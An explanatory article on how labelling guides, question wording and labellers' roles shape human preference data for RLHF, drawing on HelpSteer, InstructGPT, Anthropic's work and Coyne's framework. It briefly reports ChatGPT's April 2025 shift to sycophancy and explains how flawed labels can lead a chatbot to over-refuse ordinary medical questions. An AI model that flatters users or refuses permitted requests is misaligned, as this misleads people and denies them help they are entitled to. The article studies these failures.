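# How Written Instructions and Working Context Shape Human Preference Labels

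## What preference labellers do and what their instructions contain

Preference labellers, often called annotators or raters, compare responses that an AI model has written to the same prompt and record which one is better. Each recorded judgement is a preference label. Companies that build chatbots pay large numbers of people to do this, and the labellers work from a labelling guide that contains definitions, rules and examples. Developers use the labels to train their models, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to produce the kind of response that people are predicted to prefer.

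Developers need the labels because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most requests. Software can check a sum but not whether a story has enough creativity or pace, an example *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses to explain why human feedback still matters. People can compare two stories far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this difference as one of the main reasons preference labels work so well. Developers also use AI models as judges, though Lambert says it is unknown what proportion of the labels for the latest systems comes from them.

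### From a prompt to a trained model

Most companies keep their labelling private. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to produce it, and the largest recent public collections are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. HelpSteer3-Preference holds about 40,000 comparisons, and its documentation is detailed enough for a reader to follow one item from start to finish.

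Each item starts with a message that a real person sent to a chatbot, which the NVIDIA team took from a public collection of conversations. Two models from a pool of 17 each write a response. Three to five labellers, working independently, then read the conversation and both responses. Each picks one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" (recorded as −3) to "Response 2 is much better" (recorded as 3), and justifies the choice in a sentence or two. They may look up facts online but may not use AI tools. If even one labeller declares both responses invalid, the item is removed.

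Wang and colleagues keep the three labels that are closest together, average them and round the result. If four labellers give 2, 2, 1 and −2, the researchers drop the −2 and the final label is 2, meaning that Response 2 is better. If even the three closest labels are more than two points apart, the researchers discard the item because they believe the task was too subjective or the labellers missed something important.

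The label now goes into the training of a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer, so that it reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. The standard way to learn scores from comparisons is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two responses to the same prompt, and r(A) and r(B) are their scores. P(A preferred to B), the probability that a labeller picks A, equals sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)). The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718, turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with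 other scores.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the labeller chose. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scored that response two points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scored it two points below. A label that contradicts a confident score therefore has a large effect on the model, and the effect is the same whether the labeller thought for ten minutes or clicked the wrong button.

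Finally, the developer trains the chatbot. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, summarises the sequence in four steps: people rank responses, and the developer combines their rankings, fits a reward model to them, and uses it to tune the language model. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train on the labels without a separate reward model. When there is one, it scores responses that no labeller has read, using whatever pattern it found in the labels.

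Reducing a person's preferences to one number is a strong simplification. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that it can be done if the preferences obey certain axioms, for instance that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's book, lists ways real labels break these conditions: preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and have several dimensions. Lambert still calls the Bradley-Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair if it is treated as a model of the labels rather than a finding about the people.

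### The parts of a labelling guide

A developer usually buys labels through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages labellers. The two agree on the instructions before work starts, and Lambert describes these as an intricate document full of details, corner cases and priorities. In his example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and the developer can expect to throw out more of those early labels.

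Guides vary enormously in length, but the same parts recur, and most of them appear even in a very short example. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reprints the instructions that its researchers gave to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who were paid one cent per comparison. One sentence states the aim, which is to decide which of two answers better fits a given preference. The instructions then define two criteria. Helpfulness covers whether the answer addresses the question directly and correctly, stays on topic and gives useful information, while verbosity covers whether its length and detail are appropriate. The researchers warn that the two may conflict and set their priority as a pair of numbers, 0.7071 and 0.7071, which amounts to equal weight. It is hard to know how workers apply these weights, because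 the numbers don't specify how much excess length should offset a useful fact.

Examples can fill some of that gap. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, about 200 labellers in the United States rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their guide defined each attribute, listed the criteria for every rating level and included some annotated examples. Labellers can easily agree with a definition of coherence but find it hard to apply, and a sample response with its rating at least shows them how someone else applied it.

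Guides also include rules for particular kinds of work. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked labellers of non-English conversations to penalise responses in the wrong language, and asked labellers of code to check its comments and style. Many projects also need escalation rules, which specify the items a labeller should pass to someone else.

### Project Lily

A recent commercial guide became partly public in September 2026, when the technology news site 404 Media reported on leaked documents from OpenAI. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) revealed that the company hires hundreds of contractors, under the name Project Lily, to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. Anthropic and Google also have people review some conversations, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks after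 the Lily story, *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors do the same for Microsoft's Copilot.

A Lily labeller picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. The labeller then summarises what the user seems to be asking for before rating and critiquing a set of responses. The username is hidden, but a "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt, outlining what the person has used ChatGPT for and perhaps where they live. The guide includes an escalation rule for tasks with possible safety concerns or personal information. A developer can turn ratings like these into comparisons. Lambert describes one simple way, which is to pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

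One sentence in the guide defines an excellent response as one that reflects an understanding of what the user intends and provides "helpful and accurate assistance" in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". This definition is hard to apply, though few people would object to it.

A user might write that their dog died last night and ask whether a pharmacy will take back its unused tablets. One response answers in two lines. Another opens with condolences, gives the same answer and adds advice on storing the tablets safely in the meantime. Whether the extra advice is helpful or padding depends on what the user wanted, which the labeller has already decided when summarising the request. Two labellers who summarise it differently can therefore rate the responses differently, even if they apply every criterion in the same way.

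"Appropriately warm" calls for a view on how much sympathy software should offer a stranger about a dog. People will differ on that because of temperament and upbringing, and no guide is likely to remove those differences. "Natural" is an odder standard, because a friend might naturally say they "know what it's like", but OpenAI forbids ChatGPT that phrase, along with openings such as "as a chef, I like to", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Labellers also look out for excessive "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and flattery. They therefore have to judge whether a response sounds like a person without claiming to be one.

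The project does not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, according to Tech Times UK, so a fluent response with a subtle error could still be rated highly, even though "accurate" seems the most clear-cut word in the definition. One labeller, reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, called the job "very rote" but also complained that the rules keep changing and often clash. The job can feel rote even under such rules, because after a few hundred tasks a labeller has probably settled on their own reading of "warm" and no longer notices that it is a choice.

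### Noise, bias and agreement

In a statistical survey of RLHF, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and often heterogeneous, meaning that it differs between people or groups. How much the errors in this feedback affect training depends largely on whether they cancel out.

Noise is variation that follows no pattern and averages out over many labels. A labeller who occasionally clicks the wrong button adds noise, because the slips favour A about as often as B. If 80 of 100 careful labels would favour A and one label in ten flips at random, the expected count for A drops to 74, so A still wins but by a smaller margin.

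Bias is error in the same direction across many labels, so collecting more labels does not remove it. If most labellers prefer long answers regardless of content, doubling the number of labellers only reinforces the reward model's preference for length. Lambert lists several common biases, including length, formatting, sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of truth) and prefix bias, where the opening of a response has a disproportionate influence on the choice.

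In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had looked beneficial individually may have combined to cause the problem, including changes meant to make better use of user feedback. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company wrote that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". This feedback consisted of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users, not paid labellers, and was only one suspected cause. But if paid labellers slightly favoured flattery, a reward model trained on their labels would learn that preference in the same way.

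The usual check on label quality is agreement, the share of items on which two labels match. The labels may come from two labellers, or from one labeller at two different times. Raw agreement flatters everyone, because some matches happen by luck: two people who toss coins to choose between A and B will match half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

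The top of the fraction is the improvement over chance, and the bottom is the largest improvement possible. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two labellers match on 80% of items and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.60. If chance agreement is 70% instead, kappa falls to 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33. Chance agreement gets that high when one answer dominates, for instance when both labellers call about 82% of responses acceptable.

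HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.89, weighted so that large gaps on the six-grade scale lower it more than small ones. That is very high, but Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing the outlying labels and the items with the widest disagreement, and they list this filtering among the reasons for the result. Agreement among all the original labels was presumably lower. Kappa also cannot reveal a bias that all labellers share, because labellers who all like long answers will still agree with each other.

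Asking labellers to explain their choices helps show what drove them, but only up to a point. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort labellers' written justifications by the factors they mentioned. Factors close to the guide's criteria appeared in 90.1% of the justifications, style in 5.9% and sycophantic factors in 1.4%. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance had worked. That may be right, but labellers who know that the guide is about substance have good reason to explain their choices in those terms, even if something else decided them.

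Preference labels can also differ between vendors. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI supplied the labels for general, science and coding prompts, which cluster around a clear "better" for one of the two responses. Another vendor, Translated, supplied the multilingual labels, which cluster near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labellers, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger verdicts. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection, so the responses differed less. But the coding prompts also came from ShareGPT and received strong verdicts, so the collection's age can't fully explain the difference.

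*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian report about a rater of Google's AI whose employer cut her time per task from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each, and she began to doubt the quality of her ratings. Lambert still considers it an open question how the workplace shapes preference data.

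A labeller may prefer the short answer about the dog's tablets because of a rule in the guide, their own reading of "warm", a personal dislike of condolences from a machine, or having four minutes left on the timer, but the reward model receives the same label in every case.

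## Deciding whose judgement the labels should express

A project has to decide whose opinion its labels record before it writes questions or recruits anyone. A labeller who dislikes condolences from a machine may still know that the company wants warmth. If that labeller picks the brisk reply about the dog's tablets, the label accurately records their own taste but is wrong as a prediction of what the company prefers.

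Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that developers rarely choose openly whose judgement the labels should express. He distinguishes three roles for labellers, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and explains how a project should recruit, instruct and check labellers in each.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, labellers answer as the designers would if the designers had time to read every item. The project should therefore recruit people who are likely to reproduce the designers' judgements, and drop those whose labels differ too much from them. It can ask labellers, "Which best fits company policy?" The main way to check their work is with gold items, whose labels the designers fix in advance, though measuring agreement between labellers also helps. Since the labels should capture only the designers' view, disagreement counts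 as noise, and a single winning answer per item is usually enough. Designers can overrule any label they dislike.

Labellers in the evidence role know something that the designers don't. If this is a fact, such as whether a claim is true, the project should recruit for expertise and word the question so that people draw on what they know. People who know the subject should converge on the same answer, so agreement is informative and taking the majority makes sense. If three labellers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 78% of the time. The gain shrinks if they all learned the same mistake from the same source.

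Labellers can also give evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. This works like an opinion poll. The project needs either a representative sample or people who are unusually good at judging what others think. It should record the share of labellers who gave each answer, because a 55 to 45 split is a different finding from a 95 to 5 split. Coyne advises against checking such labels by measuring agreement between labellers or by using gold items, which have preset answers, since a divided public should produce divided labels.

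In the authority role, labellers decide what the system should do, and their decision counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A lone worker on a crowdsourcing site has no such standing, so Coyne requires that the group be a random or representative sample of the population and that the designers consent to be bound by its decision. Designers can then ask labellers directly about the outcome, such as whether the system should be able to produce this response at all. Agreement among labellers is again the wrong check, because the group is setting a standard and has no outside answer to match. Majority rule is the usual starting point for combining the votes, though a minority that loses every vote has a fair complaint.

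Authority is the role people are most likely to doubt, and Coyne answers three objections to it. One is that the word suits parents and courts but is too grand for people labelling on a screen. He replies that he means only that the labellers' decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree, and that this reason doesn't depend on the labellers knowing better.

Another objection is that labellers nearly always judge whether a response is harmful or helpful, which looks like reporting a belief. Coyne answers that many of these questions are so open, and the cases so hard, that answering them is closer to deciding on an answer than to discovering one. A labeller who only states a preference between responses may not be giving evidence about anything.

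The last objection is that labellers have no independence because designers hire them and set up the process. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then keep their distance, and developers could in principle do the same. In practice, this seems the weakest of his replies, because an independent agency usually has a statute and a budget that a minister can't quickly cancel, while a labelling contract may last six weeks. Coyne also says that designers seldom give explicit consent. A developer that wanted labellers to have authority would probably have to promise publicly to adopt their results before seeing them.

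### What goes wrong when roles mix

Evidence and authority can go together. Coyne illustrates this with an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which a jury's verdict carries weight both because jurors tend to find the truth and because the court picked them at random. Extension and evidence can also coincide if the designers only want to get the facts right, because a labeller who tracks the facts is then doing what the designers want. Extension and authority are never compatible, because choosing people for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that authority requires.

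Coyne calls one common failure self-defeat. Suppose 30% of the public finds a certain sort of joke offensive and the designers don't. If the project wants to measure community standards but dismisses labellers who disagree with the designers' answers to gold items, it will remove most of the labellers who find the jokes offensive, and the jokes will look harmless in the results.

Coyne uses the term "fragmentation" for what happens when the instructions don't specify a role. OpenAI's 2022 instructions told labellers to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't specify whose standard to apply. One labeller will then guess at company policy while another follows their own conscience, and Coyne thinks this may partly explain why agreement in published projects is often low. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, warn that reward models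 trained on large, mixed collections learn accidental features of the labelling as well as the preferences. Unstated roles could plausibly be one source of these features.

The failure with the widest consequences is misattribution, in which a company describes one role in public and uses another. A developer might remove panel members who disagree with its staff, then announce that a representative panel decided how its chatbot handles elections. If the chatbot causes harm, the panel seems partly responsible, although the company kept control throughout. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering".

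### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

Researchers who build datasets of online abuse faced a similar choice before chatbots made it urgent. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labelling. In prescriptive labelling, annotators all apply the one belief set out in the guide, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own views, and their disagreements are part of the data. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive ones.

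The distinction between prescriptive and descriptive labelling matches Coyne's roles only partly. Röttger and colleagues address what the labeller should do, while Coyne addresses why anyone should act on the answer. Extension is prescriptive, and polling a community is descriptive. But a pharmacist who checks a dose fits neither category, because the pharmacist is not applying the guide's belief or giving a personal opinion. A representative panel gives its own views, as in descriptive labelling, but the result then becomes a rule for everyone.

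Prescriptive labelling needs a guide that covers nearly every case, and whoever writes it has to choose the belief the labels will express. But outsiders can read that belief and dispute it, and any disagreement between labellers means that someone misapplied the guide or that the guide has a gap. Descriptive labelling needs many people per item. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of toxic language that gathered labels from 641 people but covered only 15 posts. Descriptive labelling also leaves the project unable to tell a sincere difference of opinion from a careless answer.

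They mainly warn against not choosing, because the resulting data is neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a rule. They could not clearly assign two of the 11 abuse datasets they reviewed to either approach. One of the two had 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, but one criterion, whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, required annotators to rely on their own opinion.

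They also ran an experiment in which 60 people in the UK, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned participants to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women, and varied only the instructions between groups.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal question | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
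| Detailed guide | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Full written criteria; set personal feelings aside | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The 73.9% is less impressive than it sounds, because a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%.

The short-definition group shows that asking an impersonal question about "criteria" isn't enough to get consistent labels. This group was asked that question and given a definition (abuse aimed at a protected group or its members), but still agreed no more than people who gave their personal opinions. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts. Labellers with a thin definition apparently fall back on their own views, even when the question sounds objective. The comparison is imperfect because only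 the detailed-guide group read a sentence telling them to put their feelings aside. That sentence seems unlikely to account for most of the 21-point gap, but the experiment can't exclude that it helped.

Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which earlier labellers had split two to one, so agreement on an ordinary mix of posts would probably be higher in every group. Their labellers also made yes-or-no judgements about short posts. Comparing two long chatbot responses involves more considerations at once, so a guide may not produce as much agreement.

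High agreement doesn't show that the guide's standard is right. If the criteria had counted a post as hateful only when it contained a word from a fixed list, the 20 people might have agreed even more closely, but they would have labelled every insult that avoided those words as not hateful. A kappa of 0.78 means that people can apply the standard consistently. Whether the standard defines hate well is open to argument, and a written guide makes it possible to have that argument.

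The choice also affects recruitment. In *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Bhandari (2023) argues that a project with precise rules can hire almost anyone, while one that leaves the definition open should look for people who share the targets' experiences. Röttger and colleagues are more cautious and recommend a varied group even for prescriptive work, because every guide has gaps that labellers fill with their own judgement.

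### Two projects from 2022

Two well-known early projects answered this question in almost opposite ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. Applicants flagged sensitive passages and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The contractors worked from detailed instructions and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

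Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", which Coyne takes as a plain case of extension. They also say that the preferences of the labellers and of OpenAI's customers influenced the model, and that they aren't claiming any of these groups is the right source. But the way they used labellers supports Coyne's reading, since labellers giving their own opinions could hardly have changed their priorities on request. During training, labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed the order because, they explained, "this is what we really care about".

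The effect of the screening is less clear. The screened labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures suggest that the test didn't produce an unusually like-minded team. They don't show that it failed, because it was meant to find people who matched the researchers and noticed harmful content.

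Anthropic's researchers gave labellers more freedom to decide what to value. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model and, at each turn, choose the more helpful of two responses. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. The researchers largely let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, hoping that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. They favoured workers who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations, and did not filter workers by agreement.

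When Bai and colleagues later compared labels on about 320 examples, they agreed with their workers only about 63% of the time. Under the extension role, this would be a poor result. If the workers were supplying independent judgement, it is harder to interpret, because some of the disagreement may reflect the judgement they were hired to provide. Bai and colleagues also had workers review each other's conversations, and found that people who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A project that dismissed people for low agreement could have lost some of its most useful contributors.

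The workers had some guidance beyond their own intuitions. They could open a page of worked examples, which included an instruction never to reward a made-up flight price and a careful answer about introducing a dog to a cat, presented as a good response. The researchers also discussed hard cases with their regular workers over Slack. Coyne, who classes the project under evidence, thinks the Slack channel was slightly self-defeating because it mixed the researchers' views into judgements that were supposed to be independent. The worked examples probably did this at least as much.

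Workers' intuition was also a weak guide to facts. Although Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. The workers weren't representative of the public either. Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 19 were white and none was 55 or older. Bai and colleagues wrote that researchers alone should not decide how deployed models behave, and suggested that an independent organisation with legal, ethical and cultural expertise might build preference datasets instead.

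### Public input since 2025

OpenAI now publishes its standard for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. The company released a first draft in May 2024 (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024) and trains its models towards the current version. The people who approve the Spec therefore have a large say in what counts as a good response, whatever an individual labeller thinks.

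OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably differ. They ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preference and explained why. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec, and the participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

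The 80% figure is a little less certain than it looks. It compares people's rankings with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI notes that this model had already trained on data about human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's. The participants also had to read English and saw only prompts that OpenAI had chosen.

OpenAI's researchers and models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and an internal review adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants. In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about public opinion and OpenAI kept the authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms this arrangement, in which anyone at the company can propose a change and a broad group of staff from different departments approves it.

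This is in tension with the first line of the 2025 announcement, that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. But OpenAI describes the internal review openly and lists legitimacy among the limits of the exercise, so it would be hard to accuse the company of responsibility laundering. Coyne himself also makes a respectable case for the company keeping the decision. He argues that if the developer decides, everyone knows who is answerable for the harm.

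OpenAI researchers have since tried to collect people's reasons as well as their rankings. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) pairs contested prompts with criteria that members of the public wrote. Scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that the researchers had not used to build the scores. These reasons make labels better evidence about public values, because a developer can see whether people chose a response for its honesty or its brevity.

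Other projects have gone further towards giving participants authority. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public supplied rules instead of labels. Researchers gathered these principles on Polis, a website for online deliberation, and trained a model to follow them. *What are human values* (2024) reports a trial in which a representative sample of 500 Americans considered three divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion, and judged which values were wiser. About 89% thought the final result was fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging because a group that claims authority needs the losers to accept the outcome, though three prompts are limited evidence.

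### A worked choice: medical advice

Suppose a user writes that ibuprofen hasn't eased their back pain and asks whether they can take paracetamol as well. One response says most adults can, gives a maximum daily dose and lists who should speak to a pharmacist first. The other is sympathetic, says it can't advise on medicines and recommends seeing a doctor. If labellers are asked only which response is better, each has to weigh the accuracy of the dose, the manner of the reply and whether it was wise to answer at all, and the label won't show how they weighed these.

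Coyne recommends splitting such a task and choosing a role for each part according to the kind of standard behind it. The dose is a matter of fact on which designers have no advantage, so it calls for evidence. The project should hire pharmacists or doctors, ask them only the factual question, and check their answers against reference works and each other. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of health conversations that *Rubricon* (2026) uses for testing, and weighted them by importance. The weights call for some caution, because deciding how heavily to penalise a missing warning compared with a muddled sentence is partly a value judgement.

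Extension suits judgements of tone, because no fact settles how warm a company's product should sound, and Coyne thinks the company has a legitimate interest in its own style. Ordinary labellers can learn that style from examples, and gold items are a fair test of whether they have. If the company wants to know what people in pain find reassuring, it should ask them rather than a doctor, whose opinion on that question has no special weight.

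Acceptable risk is the hardest part. Experts can estimate how often the combination injures someone, and perhaps how many people who are told to see a doctor never go. But those estimates can't tell them how much quick relief would justify a given number of injuries, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Coyne's framework allows either extension or authority for this decision. Extension keeps the developer clearly answerable, while authority gives a say to the patients who bear the risk.

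A representative panel can't read every response, but it could set a general rule, for example that the chatbot should answer questions about non-prescription medicines and refuse to change a prescribed dose. Trained labellers would then apply the rule, so their labels would express the panel's judgement instead of the developer's. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI similarly, with a model in place of the labellers. Letting a panel set the rule is probably better for a question that affects this many people, provided the developer commits to the rule beforehand and the rule is lawful.

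The developer still has to combine the parts into one reward, and Coyne admits that his framework leaves the weights open. Ranking the parts in a fixed order helps with the clearest cases, since a response that gives a dangerous dose then loses however kind it is. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations used a less strict order, which let labellers prefer a much more helpful output that was slightly less truthful, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice. But a fixed order doesn't help if both responses are accurate and within the panel's rule, and one is curt while the other makes the dose hard to find among warnings. Someone then has to decide how much clarity to give up for kindness.

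## Wording the question and choosing the answer format

People can label the same items differently depending on how they are asked. Röttger and colleagues got far more agreement by replacing a one-sentence definition with full criteria. Smaller changes can matter too, even when both versions seem to ask the same thing.

### Asking about features or about a rule

A developer that wants to know which responses break its rule on medical advice can show labellers the rule and ask whether each response breaks it. Or it can ask whether the response has any features the rule forbids, such as naming a dose, and let software work out the verdict. Asking about features seems more objective, because labellers only describe what they see. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two methods lead to the same verdicts in *Judging facts, judging norms*.

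The researchers wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, restrictions on dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule forbade three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty workers per item were not told about any rule and reported which features were present. If a worker reported any of them, the researchers counted a violation. Another 20 workers per item read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

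Asking about features produced more violations under all four rules, although in theory the two methods should match. The excess was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. For some individual items, asking about features produced fewer violations. The average absolute gap per item was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs. The methods differed most on disputed items. Among meals on which the workers reporting features disagreed substantially, up to 63% got significantly different results from the two methods.

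Balagopalan and colleagues think people who judge a violation give the benefit of the doubt. A worker may call a dog large when nothing depends on it, but hesitate when the answer means the dog can't live in the building. Part of the gap could also be arithmetic, because an item counts as a violation if a worker reports any one of three features. If a worker wrongly reports each feature 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items will count as violations. Arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because for 11 of the 12 features, workers who judged the rule were also less likely to report the feature. But those workers were choosing reasons for a verdict they had just given, so the two groups' answers aren't fully comparable.

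To check some other explanations, the researchers told another group of workers the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, but still asked only about features. The gap remained. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether the researchers asked about "compliance" or "violation", or whether workers gave their reasons before or after the verdict.

The gap carried over into trained models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgements of the rule. Classifiers trained on the feature labels were less accurate and more often found violations where people saw none. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, using a larger language model improved accuracy by about 2%, while using labels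 from the rule question improved it by about 5.5%. These were small classifiers with 2,000 items each, so the exact comparisons may not hold for a modern reward model. But a better model would still have the problem because it would reproduce the wrong labels more accurately.

A chatbot developer that treats every response reported to have a certain feature as a rule violation risks making the chatbot too strict. For example, if labellers report every response that names a dose, and software counts each report as a violation, the chatbot may learn to refuse questions that the same labellers would have been glad to see answered.

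### Changing only the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, went further and tried to steer people's choices. Their participants chose between two short paths, rather than two chat responses, in a simple game where a vehicle crosses a grid to reach a destination.

People can compare paths in at least two sensible ways. In the researchers' example, each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one and the destination adds 50. Suppose the destination is ten moves away. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects a coin, for a total of −2. Path B goes three moves in the right direction, for a total of −3. Someone who counts the points scored on the path will prefer A, but someone who asks which driver made better decisions will prefer B, because A ends six moves farther from the destination in exchange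 for one coin.

Training algorithms have to assume one of these ways. Most put the points scored on each path, called the partial return, into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a reward model's scores. The alternative uses regret, the number of points lost to bad decisions, and favours the path with less of it.

In a game without chance events, a path's regret is the best total available from the start minus the best total still possible after taking that path. The best total from the start is 40 points. After path B, a total of 40 is still possible, so its regret is 0. Path A has scored −2 and can still earn 37, for a total of 35, so its regret is 5. The points formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, while the regret formula gives it less than 1%. If people choose by one formula and the algorithm assumes the other, its estimate of what they want will be wrong.

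The researchers first taught everyone the scoring rules. They then tried three interventions and a follow-up in a new game, and checked how well each formula predicted people's choices afterward.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards points | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's points or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate points or regret | 10 | Significant | Significant |
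| Taught this in one game, then collected choices in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Significant but small | Slight, not significant |

Displaying the numbers worked even though nobody told participants to use them. This method is mainly a proof of concept, because a developer that could calculate the numbers would already have the reward function it is trying to learn. Teaching is more practical. In that method, participants saw a worked example and practised with feedback before they labelled 50 pairs of paths.

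The follow-up tested whether people who learned the method in the vehicle game would still use it to compare paths in a spaceship game with different scoring. People trained on points continued to use points, but training on regret made no measurable difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and the people who learned it reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already chose roughly as the regret formula predicts.

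To test wording, the researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to direct attention to points, and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to direct attention to regret. Only the question about immediate outcomes produced a significant shift, and it was small. With nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the question about decision-making.

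Wording can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted the question to make people consider the points scored and where the vehicle ended up, including any luck. Instead, it significantly moved choices towards regret, which measures only the decisions and leaves out luck.

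Labels that fit a formula more closely don't guarantee a better reward function. In the original game, both reworded questions led to reward functions that produced near-optimal play more often. But training people to count points produced labels that fitted the formula well and a comparatively poor reward function. The researchers attributed this to limits on what can be learned from points alone.

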